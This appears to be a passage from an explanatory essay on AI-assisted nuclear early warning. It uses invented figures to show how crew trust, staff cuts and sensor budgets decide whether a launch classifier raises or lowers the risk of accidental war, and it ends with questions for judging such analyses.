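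The Russian case cannot show whether regime type or vulnerability matters more, because Russia is an autocracy that also considers itself weaker than the United States in conventional war. China may be a better test. If its growing arsenal makes its leaders confident that they could retaliate, Horowitz's argument about second-strike forces implies that they will become less interested in risky automation, while his argument about autocrats implies that they will stay interested as long as they distrust their officers.

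## One early-warning system analysed twice

Suppose a nuclear-armed state buys AI that classifies possible missile launches. Two analysts could agree on every figure for the software and still disagree about whether it makes nuclear war more or less likely, because they have different views of the people who use it. An analyst can find where the answer changes by working through the case twice, first treating each state as a single actor and then including its crews and budgets.

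### AI in early warning in 2026

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. American systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to add AI. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors from odd readings.

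In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to offer software that combines satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports on missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* notice requires new data to reach the operator's screen within five seconds and each alert to carry a confidence score. The alerts must also work both for an analyst who checks them and in an automated workflow, among other arrangements, so the same product could support a careful human check or replace it.

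There is less public evidence of AI in nuclear command and control itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into it. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) also pointed out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argued that AI's influence on what commanders believe may be more dangerous than giving it authority over the weapons.

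The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was talking about analysing large amounts of data, so his statement does not show that AI already classifies launches.

### Petrov and the missing data

In September 1983 Oko, a Soviet satellite warning system, reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly caused a nuclear war. Nobody knows how close the error came to causing a war, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch.

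Petrov later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only a few missiles, a judgement based on what he knew about war rather than on the satellite data. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context. When China tested a missile in the Pacific in July 2026, for example, a leader could have mistaken the test for an attack even if a classifier had correctly labelled it a missile.

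Developers can use recordings of test flights and space launches to train software to recognise missiles, but they have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack. Horowitz points out that they would have to simulate one, which increases the risk of a flaw, because a simulation contains only what its designers thought of.

### Promises of human control

Horowitz reports that the United States, China, Britain and France have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia and the four other nuclear-armed states are not on that list. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions.

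The existing statements also cover less than they may seem to. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Early warning informs such decisions, but Shanahan notes that the document does not mention AI. The draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar wording about nuclear weapons, but the final version, which about sixty countries have endorsed, does not mention them. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, observes that the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in the command system. A launch classifier would be compatible with that statement even if it determined which alarms a human saw.

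Few experts expect governments to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Sun calls a complete ban unrealistic and suggests that China and the United States divide nuclear decision-making into steps and look for limits that both could accept. In early May 2026, CNAS (2026) reported that no talks on AI had followed the two presidents' meeting in October 2025. Later that month, the presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

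Arms Control Today says that "human in the loop" has no agreed definition and no mechanism for holding anyone accountable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* adds that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI's assessments, and recommends regular independent reviews of nuclear systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls on governments to turn the principle into operational safeguards. One such safeguard could be a minimum standard for catching false alarms, and an analyst can calculate roughly what that standard should be.

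### With unitary states

The figures in this example are invented. A million ten-minute observation periods last about 19 years. In that time the old warning system gives 100 false alarms and the AI gives 10. Crews reject 99 per cent of false alarms from either system, so the number that reach leaders falls from about one every 19 years to one every 190.

The AI also identifies a real launch a minute sooner, which, as Horowitz suggests, gives leaders more time for deliberate reasoning. The rival benefits too, because it has less reason to fear a mistaken launch and so less reason to strike first.

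Developers could check part of this forecast by running the software on archived data from years without an attack. If it gave no false alarms in 300,000 periods, or nearly six years of data, they could be 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 10 per million periods. The test would not measure how well the software recognised an attack.

Even with the AI, most alarms that reached leaders would be false. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a real attack during the 19 years, and that the system and its crews would certainly report it. An alarm that reached leaders would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real with the old system and 9 per cent with the AI. Leaders would have good reason to wait in both cases. If the AI's reputation made them more than ten times as likely to launch on an alarm, the risk of accidental war would rise despite the better software.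 A unitary state that understood these odds would not make that mistake, so the AI is stabilising in the first analysis.

### With crews and budgets

The weak point in that analysis is its assumption that crews will still reject 99 per cent of false alarms. They achieved that rate with the old system, which they knew to be unreliable. People tend to check a machine less when they trust it, and the students in Skitka's flight simulator rejected only about a third of the false instructions they received. Warning officers should do much better, but if they reject only 80 per cent of the AI's false alarms, 2 will reach leaders, twice as many as with the old system.

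Suppose these officers catch 60 per cent of false alarms and a second type of sensor exposes half of those they miss, so that together they catch 80 per cent. If the government shuts down the second sensor to save money, 4 false alarms reach leaders. Cutting the number of officers could have the same effect if those who remained had too little time to check. Horowitz warns that a state which trusted its algorithm completely might reduce the number of watch officers or remove them, leaving no one to stop a mistake as Petrov did.

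| System and crew | False alarms in a million periods | Share rejected | False alarms that reach leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| AI, crews as careful as before | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |
| AI, break-even | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| AI, trusting crews | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| AI, trusting crews after budget cuts | 10 | 60% | 4 |

To find the break-even rejection rate, r, set the number of false alarms that reach leaders with the AI equal to the old number:

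10 × (1 − r) = 100 × (1 − 0.99)

This gives r = 0.90. The AI produces a tenth as many false alarms, so crews can fail to reject ten times as large a share of them before its advantage disappears. On this measure, the AI makes accidental war less likely if crews, with the staff and sensors they have left after any cuts, reject more than 90 per cent of its false alarms, and more likely if they reject less than that.

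The standard is higher if the old crews were better. If they had rejected 99.9 per cent of false alarms, the new crews would have to reject 99 per cent. A good enough AI would make the crew's habits irrelevant to this measure. If it gave only one false alarm in a million periods, no more than one could reach leaders even if nobody checked. But to be 95 per cent confident of that rate, developers would need about 57 years of recordings without a false alarm.

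The rejection rate could fall to 90 per cent even if crews were as careful as ever. Suppose 90 of the old system's 100 false alarms were easy to recognise, and crews rejected all of them. The other 10 closely resembled an attack, and crews rejected nine, which gives the original rate of 99 per cent. If the AI removes only the 90 easy alarms, crews have less work and still reject nine of the other 10, but one false alarm still reaches leaders, so the system is no safer.

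Crews would also get less practice. The old system gave about five false alarms a year, so if five crews shared the watch, each dealt with about one a year. With the AI, each would see one roughly every ten years, and many officers would leave the job without ever rejecting a false alarm. Training could replace some of that experience, but only if somebody paid for it.

The AI could also make crews better at rejecting false alarms. With fewer alarms to investigate, they could spend longer on each. In its notice, the DIU asks for software that explains its reasoning and identifies its sources, which could help an officer notice that an alert depends on one faulty sensor. If crews rejected 99.5 per cent of false alarms, 0.05 would reach leaders, half the figure in the first analysis.

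Budget timing creates a separate danger. A ministry may promise staff savings to win approval for the AI, then cut the staff on schedule while the AI arrives late. Until it arrives, a smaller crew would have to handle the old system's alarms. If the crew rejected 90 per cent of them, the rest would reach leaders at a rate of 10 per million periods, which is worse than any case in the table.

The extra minute is also less certain. Before launching land-based missiles under attack, an American president would still have to wait for ground radar to confirm the warning, and the radar would not detect the missiles earlier just because satellite data was analysed faster. Dropping the radar requirement would remove a check on false alarms.

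An average over 19 years also does not show when the alarms come. Suppose one period in a hundred falls during a crisis, when an attack seems plausible and crews reject only half of false alarms. In all other periods they reject 99 per cent. About a third of the AI's false alarms that reach leaders would then come during a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe them.

Distrust leads to the opposite mistake. Crews who think the AI is useless might reject 99.9 per cent of its false alarms, but they might also dismiss three real warnings in ten. A state that could retaliate after absorbing an attack would still be able to do so, but one that planned to launch on warning could lose its weapons, and a rival that knew about the crews' doubts might be more tempted to strike. The break-even rate ignores this risk, so by that measure the best possible crew would reject every alarm, real or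 false.

The rival's fears depend on what it believes about the system. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. Suppose the AI and its crews work as well as in the first analysis, so that 0.1 false alarms reach leaders. The rival cannot observe this, but it reads about staff cuts and automated workflows and estimates that 4 false alarms reach them. It now thinks the risk of a mistaken attack has quadrupled, when the true risk has fallen by 90 per cent. If it responds by putting its missiles on higher alert, it makes an accident of its own more likely. The first state could reassure it by publishing minimum crew sizes, which would reveal much less to anyone trying to deceive the system than publishing the software would.

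An armed force can measure its crews' rejection rate by inserting simulated false alarms into ordinary shifts. Crews with a true rate of 90 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of rejecting 29 in a row, so doing so would be good evidence that they were above break-even. Waiting for 29 real false alarms from the AI would take about 55 years. The tests should include simulated attacks, so that crews cannot pass by rejecting everything. They should also use the staff and sensors that the budget will pay for, and someone other than the programme's managers should run them. Even then, the results would cover only the kinds of false alarm that the testers had imagined.

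### Questions to ask of a published analysis

The mistakes in this example could occur in an analysis of almost any military AI system. These questions can help a reader find them:

- What task does the software perform? A program that reliably tells missiles from clouds may be no help in telling an attack from a test.
- Do the performance figures describe the software alone or the software with its users? The first analysis took a rejection rate from crews who worked with a different machine.
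- Are the remaining errors harder to catch than the ones the software removed? If so, the old rejection rate is too optimistic.
- What happens to the savings, and when? An analyst who assumes that staff and sensors stay the same should be able to find the money for them in the budget.
- Do the rules allow leaders to use the extra time? Faster satellite analysis is of limited help if the decision must wait for radar.
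- Which mistakes does the analysis count? If it counts only false alarms, a crew that ignores real attacks will look perfect.
- Whose beliefs does it use? The rival responds to its own estimate of the system, which may be far from the truth.
- What evidence would show that the analysis is wrong?

The last question is meant to prevent the opposite error, adding institutional details until any outcome fits. In this example, once the AI is in use, anywhere from 0.01 to 4 false alarms can reach leaders, depending on trust, distrust, staff cuts and better training. Someone who wanted to show that AI is dangerous could include only the details that make it look worse. Horowitz objects that many arguments about AI and nuclear danger assume that states and individuals will behave suboptimally. Assuming that they always behave well would be just as arbitrary.

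Analysts should therefore include an institutional detail only if they have evidence for it before the outcome is known, such as a staffing plan or a test result. They should also say which number it changes and by roughly how much. In this example, trust, staffing and the second sensor all affect the number of false alarms through the rejection rate, which an armed force can test. If an analyst predicts that the crews' rejection rate will fall below 90 per cent after the cuts, 29 correct rejections in a row would seriously undermine that prediction.
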